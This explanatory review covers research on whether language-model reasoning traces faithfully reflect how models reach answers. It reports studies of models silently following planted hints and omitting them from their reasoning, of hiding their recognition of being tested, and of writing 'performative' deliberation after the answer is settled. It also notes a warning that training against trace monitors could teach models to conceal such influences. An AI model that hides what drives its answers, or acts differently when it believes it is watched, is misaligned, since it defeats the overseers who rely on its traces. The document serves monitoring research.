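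This is strong evidence that a trace can be informative without being complete, at least for problems like these. The difficulty of the problems probably helped, because a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious without a valid derivation before it. A museum's opening date needs no derivation, so it would be harder to notice that a model had taken the date from a hint. METR also used what it calls a rather unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time.

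Following work by Emmons and colleagues on Google's Gemini models, a 2026 replication by Dhoot compared simple and complex hints on 11 newer models. A typical complex hint numbered the letters from A = 0 and gave the answer as (X + D) mod 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, and the answer is C.

Every model silently followed simple hints more often than it chose the same wrong option with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two models to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the difference was at most 5 points. When models followed a complex hint, they generally wrote out the calculation.

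A less reassuring explanation for part of this result is that the models may have left complex hints unused because they couldn't decode them or weren't inclined to. Dhoot's comparison can't distinguish between these possibilities, but inability seems less likely, because in a separate test nearly all the models decoded nearly every hint when they could reason in writing.

A model can follow hints less often than another model and still be more likely to leave them out of its reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often, but GPT-5.5 was the most likely to omit the ones it followed.

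Dhoot then looked at hints that some models could decode without writing out the steps. The models could have followed these hints silently, but for every combination of model and hint type, they left the hint out of their reasoning less than 30% of the time. So needing to write a hint down is only part of why models do it. Dhoot suspects that training also encourages the habit, and warns that models could lose it if developers trained them against monitors that read their traces.

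### What developers measure now

Anthropic included hint tests in the system cards (safety and performance reports) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4. These tests only work if the model follows the hints, and as METR notes, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 often ignored them. In the September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that it had no viable dedicated test of reasoning faithfulness, because recent models seldom showed the misbehaviour that its earlier tests relied on. Dhoot's results suggest that simple hints can still be informative, since all 11 models followed them to some degree.

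Guan and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI studied a related property, how much a monitor can learn about a model's behaviour from its trace. According to Young, they found that this varied significantly between model families.

A reasoning trace can leave out the model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 studies this recognition using evidence from inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript from a set of behavioural audits, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readouts connect awareness of the test to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

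The 43% can include cases in which the model also wrote that it suspected a test, so it doesn't measure how often the model left that suspicion out. cheema mainly criticises the card for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

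## Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

A reasoning trace can also mislead a reader about when the model reached its answer. If the trace compares 1961 and 1963 for several paragraphs, a reader will assume the model was undecided while writing them, but its hidden states may have favoured 1961 from the first line. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana and colleagues use the term "performative reasoning" for text that continues as if the question were open after the model has internally settled on an answer. They don't mean that the model is trying to deceive anyone.

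They studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 exam subjects and mainly requires recall. GPQA-Diamond contains 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics that usually take several steps to answer.

### Three ways to read an unfinished trace

The researchers cut each trace at many points and tried to predict which option the model would eventually choose, whether or not that option was correct. They based the predictions on the hidden states, on the model's own output and on the text alone.

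The researchers first tried ordinary probes, which read the hidden state of one token at a time. On MMLU these predicted R1's choice only 32% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing, so R1's answer probably isn't present in the hidden state at every token. An attention probe instead takes in the hidden states of all the tokens so far and learns which ones to rely on.

In its standard form, an attention probe learns one list of numbers, *q*, for judging how relevant a token is, and another list, *v*, for each answer option. If *h*ᵢ is the hidden state at token *i* and the trace has reached token *t*, the probe calculates

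weight of token *i*: *a*ᵢ = exp(*q* · *h*ᵢ) ÷ [exp(*q* · *h*₁) + … + exp(*q* · *h*ₜ)]

score of an option: *s* = *a*₁(*v* · *h*₁) + … + *a*ₜ(*v* · *h*ₜ)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The weights add up to 1, so each option's score is a weighted average over the tokens. If three tokens had relevance values of 0, 0 and 2, the third would get about 79% of the weight. The probe then turns the four scores into probabilities the way a language model does for its next token. On MMLU, the best attention probe for R1 predicted the model's final choice 88% of the time, averaged over all points in the trace.

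In the second method, forced answering, the researchers inserted text that closed the reasoning and opened the answer, then recorded the probability the model gave to each answer letter. This method needs no probe and shows what the model would answer if it had to stop there, although the model would not normally stop so abruptly.

For the third, Gemini 2.5 Flash acted as a monitor, reading the question and the trace so far and predicting the model's choice from the wording. It was instructed not to solve the question, to treat mere discussion of an option as neutral, and to reply "N/A" if the text showed no clear leaning. An "N/A" presumably counts as a miss, so a reader more willing to guess might outperform the monitor early in the trace.

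### Easy questions and hard ones

On MMLU, the probes and forced answers were well above chance from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started much lower and improved gradually.

Boppana and colleagues summarised this by comparing how quickly the methods improved. They fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy, took the difference in slope at every 5% of the trace, and averaged the results. Roughly,

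gap = |rise in probe accuracy − rise in monitor accuracy|

If a probe's accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.95 over the trace while the monitor's rises from 0.40 to 0.95, the increases are 0.15 and 0.55, so the gap is 0.40. If both rise from 0.30 to 0.80, the gap is zero.

| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
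| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is very large for R1 but more modest for GPT-OSS, whose gap on hard questions is still about half its gap on easy ones. A gap near zero means only that the probe and the monitor improved at the same rate. The probe could stay the same distance ahead throughout, and on GPQA-Diamond it did remain somewhat ahead.

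The researchers trained the probes on MMLU and applied them unchanged to GPQA-Diamond, so late predictions on GPQA-Diamond could partly reflect the probes working less well there. Forced answering needs no training and gave nearly the same result for R1, which makes this explanation less likely.

One of R1's MMLU traces answers a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe gave option B more than 90% before the reasoning began. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. The probe's prediction did not change.

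The other question asked what `print tuple[0]` would output in Python 3. In Python 2 this prints the first item, but in Python 3 it causes an error because `print` needs brackets. The probe initially predicted B, the answer based on Python 2 syntax, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model discussed the options. At step 38 the model considered the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to C.

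Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. The researchers repeated the MMLU test with four smaller models, based on Qwen2.5, that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. It averaged 55% over the trace, compared with 73% for the 32-billion-parameter model and 88% for R1. Smaller models may rely more on the written steps because they can produce fewer answers without them. However, they differ from R1 in more than size, and many of the probes for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models trained poorly.

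### Stopping when the probe is confident

If the later text adds little, the model could stop early. When R1 stopped as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, it used 67.7% fewer tokens on MMLU and kept 96.7% of its original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond it used 33.4% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. GPT-OSS used 61.3% fewer tokens on MMLU and kept 94.9% of its accuracy, and on GPQA-Diamond it used 26.1% fewer and kept 98.2%. Lower thresholds save more tokens, and Boppana and colleagues report a maximum saving of 80% on MMLU.

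These figures are averages, so the remaining text could still have changed individual answers, correcting some and spoiling others. But they suggest that, on easy questions, a long stretch of apparent deliberation may make little difference to whether the answer is right.

### Does backtracking show real doubt?

The paper's figures support a weaker claim than the one in its abstract, which is that backtracking and "aha" moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief. If the abstract is right, a reader could treat these moments as reliable signs of doubt.

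The researchers had Gemini label three kinds of inflection point in R1's MMLU traces: reconsiderations, realisations and backtracks. They called a trace highly confident if the probe stayed at 90% or more throughout, and 215 of the 522 traces met this threshold.

| Inflection points per step | Highly confident traces | Other traces |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| Realisation | 0.004 | 0.009 |
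| Backtrack | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Total | 0.020 | 0.045 |

Over 100 steps, a highly confident trace would contain about two inflection points, and any other trace would contain four or five. If all the traces were equally long, about 24% of the inflection points would be in the highly confident ones. The true share could be lower if those traces are shorter, but a roughly twofold difference is far from "almost exclusively". The comparison group includes every trace in which the probe's confidence was ever below 90%, even if its prediction didn't shift much.

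GPT-OSS showed a similar pattern, with 0.053 inflection points per step in highly confident traces and 0.096 in the rest. Its highly confident traces had more inflection points per step than R1's less confident ones, so a reader would need to know a model's usual rate to judge its confidence this way.

The timing is even less clear. Boppana and colleagues looked for shifts of at least 20 percentage points in the probability of the probe's top answer and checked whether an inflection point followed within ten steps. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as common after such a shift as in stretches without one. The pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and for GPT-OSS it went in opposite directions on the two question sets. Changing the window or the threshold also changed the results. The researchers accept in their own summary that individual inflection points do not reliably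 coincide with shifts in the probe's confidence.

So a trace with many second thoughts is modest evidence that the model was unsure at some point, but a particular "wait" doesn't show that the model changed its answer there.

### Answers readable before the reasoning starts

Other experiments have found the answer in the hidden states before the model writes any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions. They recorded the hidden state at the colon in "Let's think step by step:" and used it to predict the final answer. The table shows how well this worked across the five models. For comparison, it also shows how much written reasoning helped one of them, Gemma 2 9B.

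| Task | AUROC of the probes | Gemma's accuracy without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Spot an anachronism | 0.988–1.000 | 87.4% → 87.8% |
| Judge a social interaction | 0.993–0.998 | 89.8% → 88.6% |
| Judge whether a sports sentence is plausible | 0.808–0.961 | 77.8% → 89.0% |
| Check a logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 65.4% → 89.6% |

The probes did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helped Gemma most. This result, from different models and a simpler probe, fits the contrast between MMLU and GPQA-Diamond.

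Cox and colleagues also tested whether the signal affects the answer. While the model wrote, they pushed its hidden states towards the opposite answer. This often flipped the answer, and did so more often than pushes of equal size in random directions. Sometimes the model wrote a false premise to match the new answer, as in one sports question where it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. At other times the premises stayed true but the conclusion no longer followed from them. However, the push continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have caused some flips by directly affecting the last word. In the one reasoning model they tried, the probes had some success but the pushes rarely changed the answer.

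*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) found a similar early signal for decisions on whether to call an external tool. Altering the signal changed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and test, and the reasoning often justified the new decision.

Refusals are also predictable early in the reasoning. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) gave four open-weight reasoning models thousands of harmful and harmless requests. A probe on the hidden state at the first token of the trace could predict whether the model would refuse, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. The token itself was a poor predictor, so a reader could not have seen the decision in the text at that point.

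Ri and colleagues then cut traces at several points and sampled eight replies from each one. They scored disagreement from 0, if every reply went the same way, to 1 for an even split:

disagreement = 4 × share refusing × share complying

After only 20% of the trace, the average score was below 0.2, where a 95% to 5% split scores 0.19. The text still went back and forth between refusing and complying, but about 74% of these switches happened when at least 95% of sampled replies already had the same outcome.

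An early decision may be reasonable when a request is obviously harmful or harmless. Turning reasoning on still changed the usual outcome for up to 30% of prompts, depending on the model, but no model became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

### Errors planted in the trace

If a model already has its answer, a mistake in the written reasoning should rarely change that answer. Jia and Mu (2026) tested this in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* by altering one step in a trace that had led to a correct answer. For example, they changed a 2 to a 7 or inserted a confident claim that a wrong option was right. They then deleted everything after the altered step and had the model continue from there. The table gives the share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer.

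| Questions | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

For Gemma and Llama, errors led to wrong answers more often on harder questions. The kinds of error differed between the question sets, so Jia and Mu also compared the same kind of error across sets. Changed numbers led Gemma to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time in school mathematics and 64.5% of the time in harder multi-step arithmetic. Among MMLU subjects, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. Questions about global facts mostly test recall, so whether the model is sure of the answer without reasoning seems to matter more than whether the question calls for reasoning.

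The distilled R1 model was less affected and showed no steady rise with difficulty. Jia and Mu think its training taught it to check its own work, but they selected longer traces, which may also have distorted the pattern.

They suspect that their labels overstate the damage on BIG-Bench Hard. In a random sample, human annotators put Gemma's rate on that benchmark at 24%, compared with 44% under the original labels. The annotators' figure was still higher than their 15% for MMLU and 0% for school mathematics.

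Recovering from an error doesn't prove that the model had its answer all along, because it kept writing after the altered step and could have redone the calculation from the question or earlier steps. The experiment shows that one wrong step often has little effect on easy problems, but not that the model could have solved them without the text.

### A settled answer or a first guess

A probe that predicts the final answer might be detecting the option that the trace is about to mention rather than the model's decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained separate probes for the next option and the final answer. They tested the probes on Qwen3.5-4B as it worked through artificial logic puzzles, just before it first mentioned a wrong candidate. The probes identified that candidate 96.6% of the time but the final answer only 22.1% of the time,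 close to the 18.6% expected by chance.

The result reversed when the test used MMLU, a different model (Qwen3-8B) and an attention probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater*. The probe's accuracy was 63 percentage points above the baseline for the final answer and 23 points above it for the next option. Its accuracy for the final answer was already 40 points above the baseline before the trace had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer only 11.5% of the time, so its accuracy didn't come just from working out the correct answers. This supports Boppana and colleagues' use of such probes on MMLU, though Han and colleagues couldn't establish why the two tests disagreed.

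There is also evidence that models use such signals. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that removing the signal for the answer from the hidden states of a 32-billion-parameter R1 model changed whether it answered correctly in up to 55% of cases.

Even so, the model might not give the predicted answer if it had to stop. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and reports that when researchers asked the model for its answer partway through, the answer usually became stably correct only near the end of the trace. On MMLU, forced answering largely resolves this objection, because R1 often gave its eventual answer when researchers stopped it at the start.

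Further reasoning can still overturn that answer, as in the Python example, where the probe had reached 90% for the option that R1 later abandoned. Even a well-calibrated probe should be wrong about one time in ten at that level. The percentage is the probe's estimate of the trace's final answer and does not directly measure the model's confidence in that answer.

On the anachronism task, Cox and colleagues' probes predicted the models' answers almost perfectly, and the models didn't need their reasoning to reach those answers. But when the researchers replaced that reasoning with a misleading argument, every model switched its answer more than half the time.

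*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) gives a small example in which a model's reasoning may have overturned its first guess. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The model nearly always recommended walking, although the right answer is to drive because the car has to be there. In five of six runs that ended with "drive", a tool for interpreting hidden states still indicated "walk" immediately before the recommendation. Either the model changed its answer very late or the tool was picking up something other than its decision. The tool's accuracy depended heavily on wording. In a check on runs that recommended walking, it identified the answer in 11 of 16 cases with one wording of the question and 2 of 16 with another.

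Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point at which a model moves from a first guess to a lasting answer. They forced three reasoning models to answer after each sentence of their traces, and kept only traces in which reasoning had clearly helped. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence. Before that sentence, the models often favoured other answers with high confidence and later dropped them. The answer rarely changed afterwards, even though the models went on to write questions about it and recheck it in the text.

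To test the two parts of the trace, they altered 20% of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's solutions to competition mathematics problems. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when the changes came before the jump and 95% when they came after it. Later changes were somewhat less likely to affect the answer in any case, because the model could still draw on the intact earlier reasoning.

The jump came after 13% to 23% of the trace in Gemma 4 26B but after 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS 20B. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the type of model matters more than the difficulty of the question, whereas Boppana and colleagues emphasise difficulty. The two findings are compatible because Scalena and colleagues excluded questions that the models could answer correctly without reasoning, and Boppana and colleagues would expect the most performative reasoning on those questions.

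They also trained probes to distinguish a temporary guess from a final answer. For GPT-OSS 20B on mathematics problems like those used in training, the probe detected the final answer within two sentences of the jump in 92% of traces. In 6%, it signalled too early, while the model's answer could still change. On other kinds of problem, it did so in 3% to 20% of traces.

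## Words of hesitation inside reasoning: "wait" and "hmm"

Reasoning traces often contain words such as "wait" and "hmm", even after the answer has stopped changing. In a trace, "wait" can signal a change of mind, as it does when a person says it, but it can also mark a routine check or just be a habit of style.

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a real change in reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 had calculated an area of 81 for a whole triangle, although the problem gave the area of one part as 288. It wrote, "Wait, that's a problem", worked out that the coordinates it had used were only for drawing the figure, and started over.

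A routine check looks more like "Wait, but let me double-check", which *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) gives as typical of traces that have already reached the solution. An example of "wait" as a habit of style is "Wait, 2 is 2/1", which *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) quotes from a solution in which OLMo-3 used the word 36 times.

### Where the word comes from

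Kou and colleagues counted "wait" at successive stages of training. OLMo-3 7B, an open model with published checkpoints, wrote it 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after its initial training. The rate rose to 4.03 after a second stage, when the developers added reasoning traces to the data. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, then raised it to a peak of 17.0 before it fell to 12.4.

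Reinforcement learning alone rarely taught models to write "wait". The researchers examined 18 models trained this way from starting points that hardly used the word. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of the 18 models still almost never wrote "wait", and "hmm" and similar expressions didn't replace it. By contrast, 13 of 14 models began using "wait" when developers fine-tuned them on reasoning traces.

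So a model can become much better at mathematics without writing "wait", and a model that does write it probably learned to from examples. The word can still carry information. Kou and colleagues gave models partial solutions with and without a planted arithmetic error, and checked whether a word of reconsideration appeared within two sentences. After reinforcement learning, OLMo-3's use of these words better distinguished errors from correct steps, but the model was also more likely to use them in general.

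### Hidden states before "wait"

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, looked for the causes of "wait" inside an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. They broke the model's hidden states into 32,768 features and estimated how much each one affected the probability of "wait" just before the model wrote it. They kept the 50 features that raised this probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

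They then strengthened or weakened each feature while the model searched for three prime numbers that add up to 100. Depending on the feature, the model returned to its initial approach, repeatedly wrote that it didn't know, brought up irrelevant facts or gave a final answer. Strengthening one feature led the model to write a conclusion, while weakening it led to a question about whether there was another possibility.

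The hidden state before a "wait" therefore contains features that can change what the model does next. But many of the features that made "wait" more likely seemed to do little else. Strengthening them produced strings such as "WaitWait", and weakening them made the word disappear. The more varied changes in reasoning came mostly from features that made "wait" less likely.

These changes in reasoning didn't bring much benefit. The unaltered model had solved 81 of 100 MATH-500 problems. When the researchers strengthened one of four features during the first 100 tokens, accuracy on the same problems was 79% to 84% for three of the features and 61% for the fourth, and the typical reply grew by 21% to 45%. The example behaviours come from a single prompt and a single small model.

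### Before and after the jump

Hwang and colleagues sorted each "wait" by its timing. They cut traces at many points, asked the model for its answer and recorded the probability of the correct one. As in the experiments by Scalena and colleagues, this probability often rose suddenly. They placed the jump where this difference was largest:

jump = average of the next four measurements − average of the previous four

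For example, if the averages were 0.90 and 0.15, the jump would be 0.75. Hwang and colleagues call a "wait" before the jump a "rethink" and one after it a "recall". Phrases such as "Wait, but actually" tended to come before the jump, and double-checks after it. The labels depend only on position, so a "wait" labeled a "rethink" did not necessarily lead to any reconsideration.

They compared two models built on the same 32-billion-parameter base. DeepSeek trained one on about 800,000 examples, while the other, s1.1, learned from about 1,000 reasoning traces. Before the jump, s1.1 wrote "wait" about 1.5 times as often as the DeepSeek model. But in the DeepSeek model, a "wait" before the jump was about four times as likely to precede a rise of more than 80 percentage points in the probability of the correct answer. A thousand examples seem to be enough to teach a model to write "wait", but not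 to use it as effectively. The analysis is correlational, so the probability might have risen without the "wait".

Even within one trace, "wait" can vary in usefulness. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes a trace from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in which the second "Wait" helped the model correct its reading of an operator. The ninth and twelfth, much later, led into long, less useful passages. Scalena and colleagues found that a "wait" usually changes little after the answer has settled. Boppana and colleagues found only a loose link between backtracking and a probe's confidence.

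### Apparent "aha" moments

DeepSeek's researchers highlighted "aha moments" in which R1-Zero wrote "wait" and re-evaluated its approach. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, tested whether such moments improve accuracy. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with reinforcement learning on cryptic crosswords, mathematics and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. At regular points in training, they sampled eight solutions to each problem at each of four temperatures, more than a million traces in total.

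GPT-4o then labelled traces that both contained a cue such as "wait" and showed the model switching strategy partway through. Only 6.31% of traces met both conditions.

| Model and task | Traces with a switch | Accuracy without a switch | Accuracy with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, crosswords | 1.22% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, mathematics | 2.65% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.32% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
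| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 1.50% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 5.04% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

For the smallest model, the paper gives an overall accuracy of 2.57% in traces with a switch and 16.44% in traces without one. This comparison is misleading because about 83% of the traces with a switch came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved either way. The mathematics results are more informative, but problem difficulty could still affect them, since models may switch strategy more often on hard problems. Among traces for the same problem, the smallest model's gap in mathematics shrank from about 18 percentage points to about 8. In crosswords, the apparent benefit of switching shrank to about 3 points, which could have been chance.

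They also defined a stricter "aha" moment, in which a model begins to benefit from switching on a problem it had consistently failed earlier in training. Only 1.79% of samples met this definition.

It is less clear how well these findings apply to large reasoning models. The paper also tested R1, but gives conflicting figures for how often the model switched strategy, with 4.96% in one table and at most 0.25% in the text.

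Prompting the models to reconsider worked better than waiting for them to do so. When the researchers asked the smallest model to try again with the cue "Wait, we need to reconsider", its accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right ones to wrong. Accuracy in crosswords rose by less than half a percentage point. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the cue from that of a second attempt.

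### Banning the words

If "wait" is essential to reasoning, a model that can't write it should do worse. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) stopped models from writing 17 words by giving the words' tokens very low scores. The list included "wait", "hmm" and "maybe", but also ordinary words such as "but", "now" and "any". The table shows the results on three sets of competition mathematics problems, averaged over five runs.

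| Model | Problems | Accuracy before and after the ban | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AMC 2023 | 91.3% → 95.5% | −30% |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2024 | 73.3% → 71.3% | −16% |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% → 68.0% | −31% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | AMC 2023 | 90.0% → 96.0% | −28% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | AIME 2024 | 70.0% → 69.3% | −26% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | AIME 2025 | 59.3% → 62.7% | −23% |
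| Qwen3-32B | AMC 2023 | 97.5% → 96.7% | −13% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 | 81.3% → 83.3% | −16% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% → 64.4% | −14% |

The traces became shorter with little consistent change in accuracy. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. Some of the gains may come from a length limit, because the researchers counted a trace as wrong if it was unfinished after 32,768 tokens.

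Banning the words didn't stop the models from checking their work. In one example, Qwen3-32B still rejected a false solution and tested its answer in both original equations. It left out the repetition in its usual trace, which had derived essentially the same algebra five times.

Smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned by imitating other models' reasoning, did much worse under the ban, with accuracy falling by more than 12 percentage points on AIME 2025. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dependence in two models that had learned from R1's traces. Suppressing nine words of doubt cut their performance by around 10%, even though the models sometimes expressed doubt in other ways.

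Kim and colleagues then tried to remove the habit through training. They asked each model to reason without expressing doubt, collected 800 of its correct solutions and trained it on them. A 32-billion-parameter R1 model fell from 80.0% to 43.3% on AIME 2024, and a 7-billion-parameter one fell from 50.0% to 30.0%. These models seem to need some way to stop and question their work, even if the particular word they use doesn't matter.

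### Training amplifies doubt

A model may need to express doubt to solve hard problems without its doubts being a good guide to its errors. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models, mostly from the same families. They collected 15,282 traces from 15 models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on six sets of text or image questions. GPT-4o labelled nine behaviours in each trace, and the researchers calculated

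lift = accuracy when the behaviour is present − accuracy when it is absent

The table shows four of the behaviours. The lift values are for text questions. The last column gives the same comparison between eight traces for the same question, using the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B on 250 mathematics problems.

| Behaviour | Reasoning models | Chat models | Lift (points) | Same question (points) |
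|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing doubt | 25–85% | 4–28% | −13.9 | +0.6 |
| Testing hypotheses | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1.0 | +4.8 |
| Correcting itself | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12.4 | +26.7 |
| Confidence that fits the reasoning | About equal | About equal | +79.6 | +30.5 |

Reasoning models expressed doubt far more often, but their doubts did not reliably indicate errors. Across all text questions, traces with doubt were less accurate, probably because models express more doubt on difficult questions. When traces for the same question were compared, the difference in accuracy almost disappeared. Actual self-correction was a much better sign, especially after the model had made a mistake.

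The large lift for well-matched confidence may be inflated, because GPT-4o was given the correct answer while labelling and may have been more likely to label confidence as justified when the model was right. A manual check of 120 traces agreed with 95.1% of GPT-4o's labels for six key behaviours, but lift can't show that a behaviour causes success.

Other measurements also link hesitation to wrong answers. In the DeepSeek model that Hwang and colleagues studied, the average probability of starting a paragraph with "Wait" was 15.4% in correct traces and 25.8% in incorrect ones. *Know When to Stop* (2026) found more self-contradiction in a 4-billion-parameter model's incorrect traces, even among traces of similar length. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found denser hedging in failed attempts at one set of puzzles but no clear effect on another task. So frequent hesitation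 may be a weak warning sign across many questions, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right.

### Doubt about the next word

"Wait" may reflect uncertainty about how to continue the text, which is different from uncertainty about the answer. Researchers measure the former with entropy, which is higher when the probability is spread over more tokens:

entropy = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

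Suppose a trace about the museum has just reached 1961, and the next token is equally likely to be "Wait", "So" or "The". The entropy is about 1.58 bits, compared with 0.16 if one token had a probability of 98% and the other two had 1% each. All three continuations might still end in 1961, so the entropy of the next token could be high even when the answer is certain.

Kim and colleagues had several models score existing reasoning traces and found that "Wait" and "Alternatively" tended to occur at points of high entropy. But an uncertain model won't necessarily change its approach. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro averaged entropy over whole traces, higher entropy went with more strategy switches in crosswords but fewer in mathematics.

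Expressing doubt can still help a model recover from an error. Kim and colleagues took failed solutions from two Qwen3 models that had no reasoning training, cut them at various points and inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" About 15% of the failed solutions then reached the right answer. When the researchers cut the solutions near the end and let the models continue without an added phrase, almost none recovered, so retrying the ending doesn't explain the benefit.

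On their own, models often express doubt about correct reasoning. In four reasoning models, Kim and colleagues looked at corrections that began with doubt rather than a visible error. On average, only 24.4% of them occurred in reasoning that was wrong. Whether these doubts are a useful warning depends on how common errors are. If 10% of the reasoning was wrong, they would be, but if 25% was wrong, they would be no better than chance.

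Many checks also fail to correct the error. Chen and colleagues examined what R1 and QwQ did after reaching a first answer to a mathematics problem. R1 corrected only five wrong answers, all by changing the format. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

When the researchers instead prompted the models to identify the cause of the failure, consider alternatives and adjust their strategy, the models fixed 43 of 62 wrong answers. But the researchers used this prompt only on answers they knew were wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how many correct answers it would make wrong. Chen and colleagues also report that MiniMax-M2, a newer model, monitored its own work more effectively, so these results may understate how useful checking is in newer models.

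## Whether longer reasoning means a harder problem or a weaker answer

Users can see how much reasoning a chatbot wrote before an answer without reading it. When a person thinks for a long time, it often suggests that the question is hard. It can also mean that the person is stuck, which is a reason to trust the answer less. Researchers have tested whether longer reasoning from a chatbot indicates a harder problem or a less reliable answer.

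### Problems that take people longer

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, compared the length of models' traces with the time people took on the same problems. They counted tokens because, as MIT News, in *The cost of thinking*, explains, a model's processing time depends more on the hardware than on the problem.

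The published study covered seven kinds of problem. Within each kind, the models tended to write more on the problems that took people longer. The same pattern held across kinds, with arithmetic the least demanding for both models and people, and ARC puzzles the most. In an ARC puzzle, the solver has to work out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid.

The researchers point out that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right. They think the real computation probably happens in some form other than language, so they don't conclude that models solve problems the way people do.

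Several critical letters followed in 2026 in *PNAS*, which had published the study. Han-yu Wang (2026) summarises the exchange in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*. Dujmović objected that similar behaviour doesn't establish a similar mechanism. Hu objected that the text may be a kind of scaffolding whose length doesn't directly measure mental effort. In two replies, de Varda and colleagues argued that the pattern is real and worth explaining, but left open what causes it.

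In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) varied how much reasoning GPT-OSS 120B wrote on six of the tasks, from none to the amount it writes at its high-effort setting. Its accuracy barely changed on five of them. The model also used about as many tokens to add one-digit numbers as two-digit numbers, although people take longer to add two-digit numbers. Vankov and colleagues suspect that models have learned to copy a pattern in their training data, where harder problems come with longer worked solutions.

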